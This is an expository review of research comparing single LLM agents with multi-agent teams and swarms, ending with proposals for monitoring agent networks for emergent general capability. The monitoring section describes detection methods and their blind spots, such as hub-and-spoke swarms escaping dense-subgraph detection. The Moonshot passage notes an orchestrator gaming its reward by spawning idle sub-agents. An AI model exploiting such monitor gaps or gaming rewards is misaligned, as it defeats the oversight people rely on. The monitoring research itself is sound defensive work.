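They ran each architecture with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the strongest. Only eight models were available for two of the six benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, so there were 260 configurations in all. The table shows the single agent's average success rate and how much higher or lower two kinds of team scored relative to it.

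| Benchmark | Type of work | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
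| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The 80.8% gain on financial analysis was a rise in success from 34.9% to 63.1%. Decentralised teams did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). The change averaged −0.3% across all benchmarks and team designs.

The way a task divides explains much of the difference. To make a diorite wall in one PlanCraft task, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite into place and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigns one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent can already see the inventory. Only the third agent does anything necessary. In financial analysis, by contrast, one agent can study news and regulation while others read company filings or assess operations, and the orchestrator can combine their findings.

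The best result for teams therefore comes from almost the same task as Tomašev and colleagues' example of a financial report produced by four agents. This result also partly answers the objection that one agent with all the tools could replace the four, because every architecture here had the same tools. But the teams may have had more opportunity to use them. Kim and colleagues report matching the total number of steps, yet the settings they list allow a single agent 10 steps and the three workers in a centralised team a combined 45. On average, a single agent took 7.2 turns and a centralised team took 27.7. Some of the gain on financial analysis may come from those extra turns, since an agent that stops early reads fewer documents.

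Larger teams need many more turns. Kim and colleagues fitted the total as

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

where n is the number of agents. By this formula a team of ten would take about 157 turns, so under a fixed budget each agent would have very little left for its own reasoning.

### What the error figures measure

Kim and colleagues used records of each run to estimate how much coordination failures multiplied the work, counting a single agent as 1. Independent teams, which had nobody checking the answers, scored 17.2. Decentralised teams scored 7.8, hybrid teams 5.1 and centralised teams 4.4.

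Final results differed far less than the seventeenfold figure might suggest. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, independent teams on 63.0% and centralised teams on 53.7%. Independent teams therefore failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents, and centralised teams failed about as often as single agents. Central checking seems to help, though on average it only brought teams back to the level of one agent.

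### The capability ceiling

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They derived this ceiling from an equation that predicts success from the model, the task and the team. In the equation, the effect of adding agents depends on

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate on the task, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect is zero when P is 0.17, which they convert to a success rate of about 45%. The rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

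The evidence for a ceiling at exactly 45% is weak. The 0.040 estimate has a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could be well above or below that level. The 0.236 estimate stops being statistically significant once the analysis accounts for similarity among results from the same benchmark. The check on 16 combinations used only 20 tasks per configuration, so each success rate is uncertain by around 20 percentage points. The single agent's success rate remains significant in the stricter analysis, which is why Kim and colleagues call the ceiling their most robust finding, but this only shows that teams and single agents both do better on easier tasks. Another term that remains significant supports the ceiling better, because it suggests that poor error control does more damage where the single agent is already strong.

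The full equation explained only about 37% of the variation in configurations left out of the fit (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler equation with only the model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents reached 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination added almost nothing. The full equation correctly predicted the best architecture for 87% of the configurations left out, but it predicted success rates on a new benchmark poorly. It also predicted that hybrid teams would do best with three newer models, but they did not do best with any of them.

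The results for those newer models also suggest that the ceiling depends more on the task than on the model's general ability. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash scored the same on a general index of ability, but as a single agent GPT-5.2 had a 45% success rate at web research, compared with 36% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for Gemini 3 Flash. The best team raised the success rate by three percentage points for GPT-5.2 and by 14 for each Gemini model. A strong model can therefore still benefit from a team on a task where it does poorly alone.

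### What messages can lose

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect single agents to win at an equal budget. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that a single agent can see, and M the messages that a team writes after reading C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is mutual information. As in the earlier result about agents with the same evidence, messages can't add information about the answer, but they can leave out something useful in C. The consequence for accuracy follows in three steps:

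1. Take the best possible method of answering from the messages alone.
2. An agent with the full context can write the same messages for itself and apply the same method, so it can be right equally often.
3. The agent may also have a better method that uses details the messages left out, so its lowest possible error rate is never higher than the team's.

The proof assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly. Real models overlook facts in long documents and get distracted by irrelevant ones, so a team that filters the material first could do better. The proof also doesn't cover private information, because it assumes the single agent has all the information the team has.

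The inequality also doesn't account for the computation that reasoning requires. A very large number determines its own prime factors, so a message listing them adds no information in this sense, but it could save an agent years of computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi makes the same point about his own version of the argument, which doesn't establish whether debate or voting does better at an equal number of tokens, a question only experiments can settle.

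Tran and Kiela tested four models on questions that require several linked facts, such as finding a person's birthplace and then the year that town was founded. They limited the tokens each system could use for reasoning and compared a single agent with five team designs. In the debate design, two agents answered and criticised each other's answers, and a third made the final decision. In the ensemble, several agents answered separately and a judge chose between their answers. The table gives average accuracy over all models and both sets of questions.

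| Reasoning budget, in tokens | Single agent | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.370 | 0.280 |
| 500 | 0.390 | 0.380 | 0.310 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.388 | 0.333 |
| 2,000 | 0.421 | 0.403 | 0.372 |
| 5,000 | 0.427 | 0.420 | 0.411 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.420 | 0.420 |

With 100 tokens the models could hardly reason. At moderate budgets the single agent led, but by 10,000 tokens its advantage had almost disappeared. With particular models, some teams beat the single agent. Debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.470 on the harder questions with 5,000 tokens, against 0.419 for the single agent. However, Gemini's budget was only approximate, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about twice as much visible reasoning in a team as alone. Telling the single Gemini 2.5 Pro agent to analyse the question first raised its score to 0.455, closing much of the gap.

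When Gemini 2.5 Flash worked as a chain of agents, it considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as it did as a single agent. This sometimes turned up an answer that the single agent had missed, but more often the team drifted away from the question. The team correctly answered 72 questions that the single agent got wrong, but got 124 wrong that the single agent answered correctly.

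Tran and Kiela also damaged the text given to the open model Qwen3-30B, to test whether teams gain an advantage when an agent can't use its context well. The single agent was still ahead when 30% of the tokens were replaced with random ones, but the team was clearly better at 70%. Masking tokens had a similar effect, but deleting them or adding irrelevant sentences did not give the team an advantage, even at the heaviest level. This supports the theory, though the single agent kept its lead until the damage was severe. The tests used only text and no tools, so they provide little evidence about tasks where agents must search or act.

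### Comparing teams with a fair rival

Many earlier studies compared a team with a single answer from one agent. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies covering 516 team configurations to see how much this choice of baseline mattered. In 123 comparisons, the team had beaten a single answer and the study also reported a stronger baseline that combined several independent answers. In 53 of these, the team did not beat the stronger baseline.

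Across 474 comparisons with single agents that had either several independent answers or a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average and did no better in 74% of cases. Teams trailed by an average of 5.1 points against several answers, but by only 1.2 points with matched budgets. The matched-budget figure comes entirely from Tran and Kiela and part of the data from Kim and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm their results. The nine studies are also not a representative sample, since six set out to question the value of teams and one supplied 180 of the configurations.

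Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a rule for future tests. A test can show that a team is better only if the single agent it is compared with has at least as large a budget. A single agent that does equally well while using no more resources than the team is enough to show that the team isn't better. The equal-budget ladder of He and colleagues rests on similar reasoning.

His own experiment shows how discussion can make a group worse. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated general knowledge and reasoning questions for three rounds and scored 56.7%. A vote among 16 separate answers scored 58.1% and used about 30% fewer tokens. The difference in accuracy is small enough to be chance. But the debating agents all gave the same wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five agents who answered separately, so their agreement would be a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

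### Agents that serve customers

The benchmarks behind the 45% rule had agents work without a user. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the rule in customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Another model played the customer, who revealed information gradually and sometimes asked for things the company's policy forbade. The team had an orchestrator that spoke to the customer, an agent that used the database and an agent that advised on policy. The three shared a limit of about four times the tokens a single agent usually needed.

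The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed basic technical checks, and tied in the other. Across the 12 combinations in the main analysis, it trailed by an average of 28 percentage points. The rule predicted that the team would do better in two cases where the single agent succeeded about a third of the time, but the team trailed by 13 and 22 points. Without the token limit, the team matched the single agent in one of these cases, at 5.5 times the single agent's usual cost, and was still 10 points behind in the other.

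Much of this failure comes from the way this team worked. Conversations that ran out of tokens accounted for 74% of the average loss. With Gemini 3 Flash, success on telecoms tasks fell from 91% to 11%. The orchestrator also had to plan without seeing descriptions of the database tools. Of the orchestrator's orders to change records, the database agent carried out only about a quarter exactly as written, and 13% named a tool that didn't exist. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not repeat the full experiment with it. A poorly connected team can therefore be far worse than one agent, even when the agent is weak, but a better design might have done much better.

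Yang and Shi also identify a statistical problem with the rule. A team's gain is its score minus the single agent's score. When the single agent gets lucky, its score goes up and the team's apparent gain goes down, so strong single agents seem to benefit less even if ability makes no difference. If the true slope between ability and gain is β, the measured slope is

λβ − (1 − λ)

where λ is the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects real differences in ability. If λ is 0.8 and ability has no effect, the measured slope is still −0.2. The equation that Kim and colleagues fitted predicts success instead of gain, so it avoids this directly, but their check on 16 combinations does not. When Yang and Shi measured ability on separate tasks, they could not tell whether teams helped strong agents less. Their estimate was compatible with a steep decline and with no decline at all.

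### Larger teams and unfamiliar partners

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of one to eight agents, all running on the same model. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, and then the first agent gave the team's answer. With models of about 70 billion parameters, accuracy often rose and then fell as the team grew. With models of seven or eight billion, extra agents only made the results worse. A team therefore seems to need members with some minimum ability, because each has to follow the discussion and recognise a good correction.

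Longer conversations might have caused the decline, since models handle long text less well. To test this, Li and colleagues added filler so that every team read the same amount. With Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy on abstract algebra still rose from 60.8% with two agents to 72.5% with four, then fell to 64.7% with eight. But each team answered only 17 questions, three times each, so the fall amounts to four answers out of 51. The general pattern is believable, but the best team size is very uncertain.

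Teams of copies also avoid a difficulty that a network of agents from many companies would face. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on mazes, both alone and in pairs where each partner had incomplete information. Models that did well alone often did much worse with a partner, and some small models that could solve the mazes alone failed almost completely in certain pairs. Having the stronger agent start before handing over to the weaker one closed much of the gap between solo and paired performance. Evaluators therefore have to test agents' skill at working with others separately from their skill at the task.

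### Why the results conflict

Different budgets explain some of the disagreement. A team can look good compared with a single agent's one quick answer, but unremarkable if the single agent gets the same budget to produce several answers. The structure of the task matters at least as much, since agents can read company filings in parallel but must follow the steps for crafting an object in order.

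The strength of the model affects how much a team can correct and how much it can spoil. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi describes this for debate with a simple model. Suppose a share p of agents start with the right answer. In each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability c and a right agent becomes wrong with probability s. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − p)c − ps

which is zero when p = c / (c + s). Above that level, a round of debate spoils more answers than it corrects. If c is 18% and s is 22%, the ceiling is 45%. If mistakes are easy to recognise, so that c is 40% and s is 10%, the ceiling rises to 80%. If agents tend to give in to confident but mistaken colleagues, it could be 20%. There is no reason for every task to have a ceiling at 45%, and a developer can raise it by giving agents a reliable way to check answers.

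### What a shrinking advantage means for networks arriving first

Once a better model passes the ceiling on a task, a team of copies no longer helps. If this happens across most work, networks lose much of the advantage over single agents that the patchwork hypothesis depends on. The 2026 journal version of the study by Kim and colleagues is titled *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

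A network could still reach general capability before a single agent does, because it only has to help with tasks that single agents can't yet do. Single agents have low success rates on those tasks, so the ceiling would not apply. But a low success rate doesn't guarantee that a team will help. Centralised teams did worse than a single agent on Terminal-Bench, where the agent succeeded about a third of the time, and the customer service team also failed on tasks where the single agent's success rate was low. For a team to help, the task has to divide into parts that its members can do, even though none of them can do the whole.

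Equal budgets are also a stricter test than the hypothesis requires. A network that costs ten times as much as a single agent would still be generally capable if it could do the work. But a single agent might do equally well with the same money. In Tran and Kiela's tests, raising the budget from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens improved the single agent by half a percentage point and the ensemble by almost five. The two were nearly level at 10,000 tokens, and larger budgets might have put the ensemble ahead.

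Most of these experiments also used copies of one model, the kind of team least likely to fill gaps in its members' abilities. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixtures of models on web research. Centralised mixtures scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, while decentralised mixtures scored two points higher. But most of these mixtures combined stronger and weaker general models, and none included specialists with different training or private information. The experiments therefore give good reason to doubt that copies of a general model will reach AGI much before the model itself does, but they provide much less evidence about networks whose members can do different things.

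## What large populations of agents have done in practice

Most of the experiments described so far used ten agents or fewer. In 2026 much larger groups appeared, in two forms. In a directed swarm, one operator owns all the agents, gives them a goal and can reorganise them at any time. In an open population, the agents belong to many different people, and nobody can make them work together. Tomašev and colleagues worry most about a network that nobody designed as a whole. Such a network would look more like an open population, but the impressive results so far have come from directed swarms.

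### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven math problems that each carry a $1 million prize. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had roughly 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is

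∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure (both scaled by the density), ν its viscosity and f any outside force. The question is whether a motion that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official problem has four versions, and settling any one of them is enough. Versions A and B claim that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. Versions C and D claim that a fluid can break down, and they allow a smooth force. The agents proved C and D. In their solution, the fluid starts at rest and its energy stays finite, but a vortex spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up without limit. The proof doesn't settle A or B, because it relies on an outside force.

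The hard part was keeping that force smooth. If you write down a motion that blows up and use the equation to work out what force would cause it, the force will usually blow up too. The agents had to find a motion in which the equation's other terms become enormous but almost cancel, leaving a smooth force f.

OpenAI organised the work in stages:

1. Researchers set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. Some groups received versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem, and others C and D.
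2. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems in about 50 hours. They showed that the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can develop a singularity without any outside force.
3. The researchers moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result.
4. They encouraged groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on to others. They also switched the agents to a newer version of the model partway through.
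5. One of the groups that had received these ideas found the proof. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The 88 hours therefore include time when many of the agents were working on something else. If the Euler group started when the others did, the concentrated effort on Navier–Stokes lasted less than 40 hours.

Specialisation probably contributed least, since every agent ran the same model and the groups differed mainly in their prompts. The contribution of communication is harder to judge. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or about one message per 48,000 tokens. Unless the messages were extremely long, agents spent most of their effort working alone. But a few messages can matter a great deal, and the Euler result may have been the most useful thing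 any group received.

Running many agents in parallel saved time. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second would need about 41 years to produce 130 billion tokens. OpenAI reports no comparison between the swarm and the same number of agents working separately, so it is unknown whether the swarm could do anything they could not.

The agents were sub-AGI in that no single model has reached AGI. But they ran an internal model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and they all had the same strengths and gaps, so none could supply a skill that the others lacked. A computer can also recognise a correct answer to the task, and earlier experiments found that groups gain most from checking on tasks of this kind. People chose the problem, moved the agents and decided which results to share. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize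 Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The system was therefore not even the weaker form of patchwork AGI, in which agents set the objectives and coordinate the work.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million. Genewein and colleagues imagine a world where almost anyone could pay for a run like this. If the cost of computation falls fourfold each year, as they conservatively estimate, a $6.5 million run would cost about $6,300 in five years and $6 in ten.

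### Teaching a model to manage others

OpenAI's researchers did much of the coordinating themselves, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI has trained a model to do it. Moonshot's system is an agent swarm in the narrower sense that *SwarmBench* (2026) uses, in which an orchestrator creates sub-agents as needed, runs them in parallel and combines their results.

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), explains the training. The orchestrator learned by reinforcement, while the sub-agents were fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. When a team fails, it is hard to tell whether the orchestrator gave bad instructions or a sub-agent did bad work. Keeping the sub-agents fixed meant that Moonshot only had to improve the orchestrator. The reward had three parts:

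r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, because otherwise it tends to end up doing everything itself. But an orchestrator can exploit that reward by creating many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards it when sub-agents complete their tasks. The last term, r_perf, scores the final result. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end of training only the final result counted.

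Moonshot also limited how long the orchestrator could take, measured in critical steps:

critical steps = the sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)

If the orchestrator takes one step to assign work and three sub-agents then take 5, 10 and 45 steps, the stage counts as 46 critical steps. If the orchestrator divides the same work evenly, so that each sub-agent takes 20 steps, the stage counts as 21. The orchestrator therefore learns to divide work evenly and gains nothing from extra sub-agents that don't shorten the longest job.

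On searches that gather many separate items, the swarm had an F1 score of 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times faster. F1 combines the share of reported items that are correct with the share of correct items that are found. Moonshot AI's product page *Agent Swarm* reports a larger gain, from 15.9% to 33.3%, on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, but gives no details of the test.

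These gains were not measured at equal budgets. Critical steps measure time, so 100 sub-agents working at once count the same as one that takes equally long. Moonshot tells customers that swarm tasks use significantly more credits than ordinary agent tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, noted that outsiders could not fully reproduce Moonshot's work and found no other company that had publicly disclosed training an orchestrator this way. Anthropic's Claude Code can also create sub-agents, but the survey did not treat this as evidence that Anthropic had trained a model to manage them.

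Dividing up the reading probably explains most of the improvement. In one of Moonshot's examples, the orchestrator created 300 sub-agents to find the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches. Each sub-agent keeps its own notes and reports only its main conclusions, so the orchestrator doesn't have to read everything. The sub-agents have different roles but share a model, and they have little need to communicate with one another. The model is general but falls short of AGI, and the swarm gives it more time and memory without adding a skill it lacks.

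Tomašev and colleagues warn that a better orchestrator could make a network much more capable without any change to its agents. Moonshot's work shows that companies can train the orchestrator separately. During training, accuracy and the use of parallel sub-agents both rose smoothly, so the developer could watch the ability grow. Customers would still see the whole improvement at once, when the developer released the new orchestrator.

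### How evenly large groups share the work

The effects of size are easier to study in groups without a trained orchestrator. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) ran groups of eight to 512 agents on coding, planning, reasoning and question-answering tasks. This was a laboratory experiment, not an observation of an open population. All the agents in a group had the same model, prompt and tools, but the researchers varied who could talk to whom. Agents could propose, revise, contradict or merge claims, and could delegate parts of the work.

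Work became more concentrated as groups grew:

| Agents | Share of work by the most active tenth | Gini coefficient | Effective share of agents contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17% | 0.20 | 88% |
| 32 | 21% | 0.25 | 81% |
| 128 | 23% | 0.31 | 73% |
| 512 | 29% | 0.39 | 64% |

The Gini coefficient is zero when all agents contribute equally and approaches one when a single agent does everything. The last column shows how many agents sharing the work equally would give the same concentration. For example, work in the group of 512 was about as concentrated as if 328 agents had shared it equally. The figures for eight agents are hard to compare with the rest because a tenth of eight is less than one agent.

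Venkatesh and Cui explain the concentration with a rule for how agents choose what to work on next. If claim i has already attracted x_i responses, the chance that an agent picks it is

P(i) = x_i^β / (the sum of x_j^β over all claims j)

β measures how strongly agents favor claims that already have many responses. Agents pick claims at random when β is zero, while at one, a claim with ten responses is ten times as likely to attract the next as a claim with one. Estimated values of β were above zero and rose with group size, so claims that gained attention early kept gaining more, and the agents involved in them became central.

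The name "intellectual elite" is misleading, because the busiest agents had the same abilities as the others and the measure counts how much they contributed, not how well. They could have become prominent through a lucky start. In a network of real specialists, attention might go to the best-qualified agent or to whichever one answered first.

Larger groups were also worse at merging their ideas. Agents made 21 merges for every 100 actions that expanded the discussion in small groups with short discussions, but only seven in the largest discussions among 512 agents. Of the runs with the most intense coordination, 68% failed. The researchers then added a rule that made agents merge their ideas whenever merging fell too far behind. Success rates rose by about 2% in relative terms for question answering in a chain of agents, and by 12% for planning in densely connected groups. This is good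 evidence that poor merging caused some of the failures, though the models tested included GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 7B, which are far weaker than those of late 2026. OpenAI's use of Codex to collect ideas from its groups may have helped the Navier–Stokes effort in a similar way.

### Two million agents on a social network

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents write posts, comment on them and vote. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied it when it had more than two million agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, software that gives each one a memory and a repeating cycle of browsing, posting and replying. The researchers added their own agents, disguised as ordinary members, which posted tasks and then left the others to respond.

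The tasks came in three tiers. The first tested joint reasoning with 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions in many fields. The second tested whether agents could combine information. One agent asked for a basketball player's total score over four years, and other agents gave the player's games per year and points per game in the comments. The third tier asked agents only to continue a count, for example by replying "2" to a post that said "1".

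Moltbook did badly on all three. Of the expert questions, 98.4% received no comments, and 0.19% received a correct answer in at least one comment. The discussion as a whole reached the correct answer on 0.14%. Answering alone, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two models that often power OpenClaw agents, scored 7.0% and 15.7%, even with reasoning switched off.

This comparison mostly measures how often agents replied, because only 35 questions received any comments. A commenter gave the right answer to four of them, and the discussion as a whole reached it on three. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered five of the 35 correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered seven. GPT-5.2 got only three right in a repeat run, so the difference on these 35 questions is too small to mean much. But the discussions showed no sign of doing better than their best comment, as they would if working together had helped.

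The researchers used a model to classify 111 of the comments. It classified 76.5% as superficial or irrelevant and only 3.6% as correctly reasoned. When the researchers removed direct answers from the discussions and showed the rest to nine models, three did better than before, one did the same and five did worse.

Agents could often do the simpler tasks but rarely took part. Of the 103 arithmetic posts, 93 received no reply from ordinary members. The other ten received 12 attempts at the problem, 11 of them correct. Of the 50 counting posts, 35 received no reply, and only six of the 17 comments continued the count correctly. Across Moltbook, not just on the researchers' posts, conversations seldom went beyond a single round, although popular posts attracted more replies.

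The evidence supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that large numbers alone do not produce collective intelligence. The agents rarely specialised or communicated effectively, and too few answered any one question for the group to gain much from parallel attempts. Although the agents were sub-AGI, gaps in ability do not explain most of their failure, since the models behind them could do many of the tasks alone.

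The agents may have stayed silent because they had little to gain from answering. A person who posted a graduate-level chemistry question on an ordinary social network might not get an answer either. An agent that solved a problem on Moltbook could expect little more than votes, whereas one in a market could earn money for its owner. The study is therefore much weaker evidence about economies in which agents pay one another for work, the kind of network Tomašev and colleagues expect.

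## How to tell when a network has become generally capable or dangerous

A developer can test a model before releasing it, but a network of agents has no release date, its members come and go, and often no single company can test all of it. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a patchwork AGI may not arrive at a clear moment. They suggest watching for four signals: groups that solve tasks their members can't solve alone, success of this kind across many types of cognitive work, a rising rate of useful new combinations of agents, and stable, closely linked subgroups that they call intelligence cores. They don't specify how to compute these signals, so whoever builds the monitor has to decide.

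### Tasks that only the group can do

The data for the first signal are the success rates of the group and of each member on the same tasks. For each task, an evaluator can compute

gap = group's success rate − best member's success rate

A large gap on tasks that the group completes reliably suggests an ability that no member has.

Too few attempts can cause a false alarm. If one member can solve a task 20% of the time, it has a 33% chance of failing five attempts in a row, and the evaluator may conclude that it can't do the task. Unequal budgets can also mislead. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that shared a forum while searching 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21. But the group used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of its finds were in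 code that the independent agents had not been told to search. In the code that both searched, the group and the independent agents found a similar number of flaws per token.

Comparing agents working together with agents working alone on the same budget helps show whether collaboration added anything. Equal budgets matter less for judging danger, because a group that finds many more flaws is a greater threat even if it only did more work. An evaluator should therefore report results both with and without equal budgets.

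Testing a network's agents individually is not enough to show what the network can do. Anthropic gave groups of four agents decisions to make, with the key facts split among the agents. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent given all the facts scored close to 100% with any of the models, so individual tests would have missed almost all of the difference between the groups.

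### Breadth

For the second signal, an evaluator needs results from many kinds of cognitive work. Tomašev and colleagues list perception, memory, creativity and theory of mind among the abilities that AGI requires, but they set no pass mark. The lowest score is more informative than the average, because a network that scores 95% in nine areas and 5% in the tenth isn't generally capable, even though it averages 86%.

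An evaluator could wrongly conclude that a network is generally capable if the tests look broad but all have answers a program can check, since current models are weakest at open-ended judgement. The same mistake could happen if people are doing the hardest parts without the evaluator knowing.

Taken literally, the proposed criterion would miss one kind of patchwork AGI. Suppose ten specialists can each do a different tenth of all cognitive tasks, and a router sends every task to the right one. The network is generally capable even though none of its members is, but no task requires more than one specialist. Evaluators should therefore also consider the full range of tasks the network can do and check whether any one member could do them all.

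### The rate of useful new combinations

The third signal requires a log of which agents worked together, what they attempted and whether they succeeded. One way to compute it is

rate = new groups that completed a new kind of task / all new groups

Dividing by the number of new groups matters because a growing network will produce more successes even if its groups are no better. If 1,000 new groups produce 20 new abilities one month and 5,000 produce 100 the next, the rate is 2% both times. A large number of agents is by itself a poor signal of capability, as Moltbook's results on the Superminds Test showed.

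The rate of new abilities depends heavily on what counts as new. A monitor that treats French and Spanish contracts as different kinds of task will record more new abilities than one that groups them together. The rate will also be high when logging first begins, because there are no earlier records to compare against, and it will jump when customers start asking for different work or when one member gets a better model and could now do the task alone.

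Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking trends as well as thresholds, in case general capability develops gradually. A trend is easier to interpret if the evaluator keeps some tasks the same from month to month.

### Finding an intelligence core

An intelligence core should be visible in the interaction graph, which is built from message records. Each point in the graph is an agent, and each line joins two agents that communicate. Tsoukatos, Jananthan and Kepner (2026), in *Agentic Network Traffic Monitoring*, recorded such traffic as matrices in a simulator where agents surveyed a virtual environment together. In a simple matrix of this kind, the entry in row i and column j shows whether agent i has contacted agent j.

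To find closely linked groups, Tomašev and colleagues point to a method by two computer scientists. Chen and Saad (2009), in *Finding Dense Subgraphs for Sparse Undirected, Directed, and Bipartite Graphs*, measure how close a group is to having every possible link:

density = number of links / (n(n − 1)/2)

where n is the number of agents in the group. Suppose agents A, B, C and D all communicate with one another, D also communicates with E, and E with F. With a required density of 0.75, the method works as follows:

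1. For each pair of agents, divide the number of contacts they share by the square root of the product of their numbers of contacts. A and B have three contacts each and share two, so their similarity is 2/3, or 0.67. A and C, and B and C, have the same score. D scores 0.58 with each of A, B and C, and 0.50 with F, because D and F both know E. E scores 0.41 with each of A, B and C. All other pairs score zero.
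2. Draw a second graph that joins every pair with a score above zero, then delete its weakest lines until it splits. Deleting the three lines at 0.41 separates E from the rest.
3. Check the density of each piece in the original graph. A, B, C, D and F have six of their ten possible links, so their density is 0.6, which is too low.
4. Continue splitting that piece. Deleting the line at 0.50 separates F. A, B, C and D have all six possible links, so the method reports them as a dense group and ignores E and F.

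The method doesn't require the number of groups to be set in advance, and it can leave some agents ungrouped. But Chen and Saad treat a link as either present or absent, so a single message counts as much as a million. Tomašev and colleagues are looking for groups that last and exchange a lot of information, so a monitor would have to discard weak links first and repeat the calculation over time to see which groups persist.

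A dense group may have no unusual ability. For example, agents that run a company's payroll could message one another constantly for years. The method can also miss a highly capable network. If an orchestrator directs ten workers that never contact one another, the network has only ten of its 55 possible links, too few for the method to detect. Moonshot's swarm is close to this shape, so a monitor would need a separate way to find hubs. Riedl's synergy measure could supplement the graph, but it didn't predict success on its own.

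### Detecting a change in behaviour

A monitor can also look for sudden changes without seeing any messages. Bridgeford and Helm (2025), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, developed a method that needs only the agents' answers to questions:

1. Ask every agent the same questions on two or more dates, several times each.
2. Use an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers. Average each agent's repeated answers to each question.
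3. Calculate how far apart the answers are for every pair of agents, including the same agent on different dates.
4. Place each agent on each date as a point on a simplified map that preserves these distances as well as possible.
5. Measure how far an agent's point has moved. Then mix its answers from the two dates, divide them at random and measure again, many times. If the real movement is larger than about 95% of the random ones, record a change.

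Bridgeford and Helm tried this on 99 agents that imitated members of the US Congress. The agents all used the same small model, but each could look up its politician's tweets up to the date of the test. The researchers asked them about public health, general politics and sweets on 14 dates between 2018 and 2024. On public health, the largest changes clustered in the two years after Covid-19 began (a rank correlation of 0.51). The pattern was weaker and not statistically significant for politics (0.34), and absent for sweets (0.01). The method can therefore detect the effect of a real event, at least when agents respond to new information about it. But the agents didn't work together, so the experiment didn't test whether the method can detect a new collective ability.

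In simulations, the test wrongly flagged 5% to 10% of agents that hadn't changed. At that rate, a network of a million stable agents would produce 50,000 to 100,000 false alarms per round. A second version, which compares whole groups before and after, requires less computation and kept false alarms near the intended 5%.

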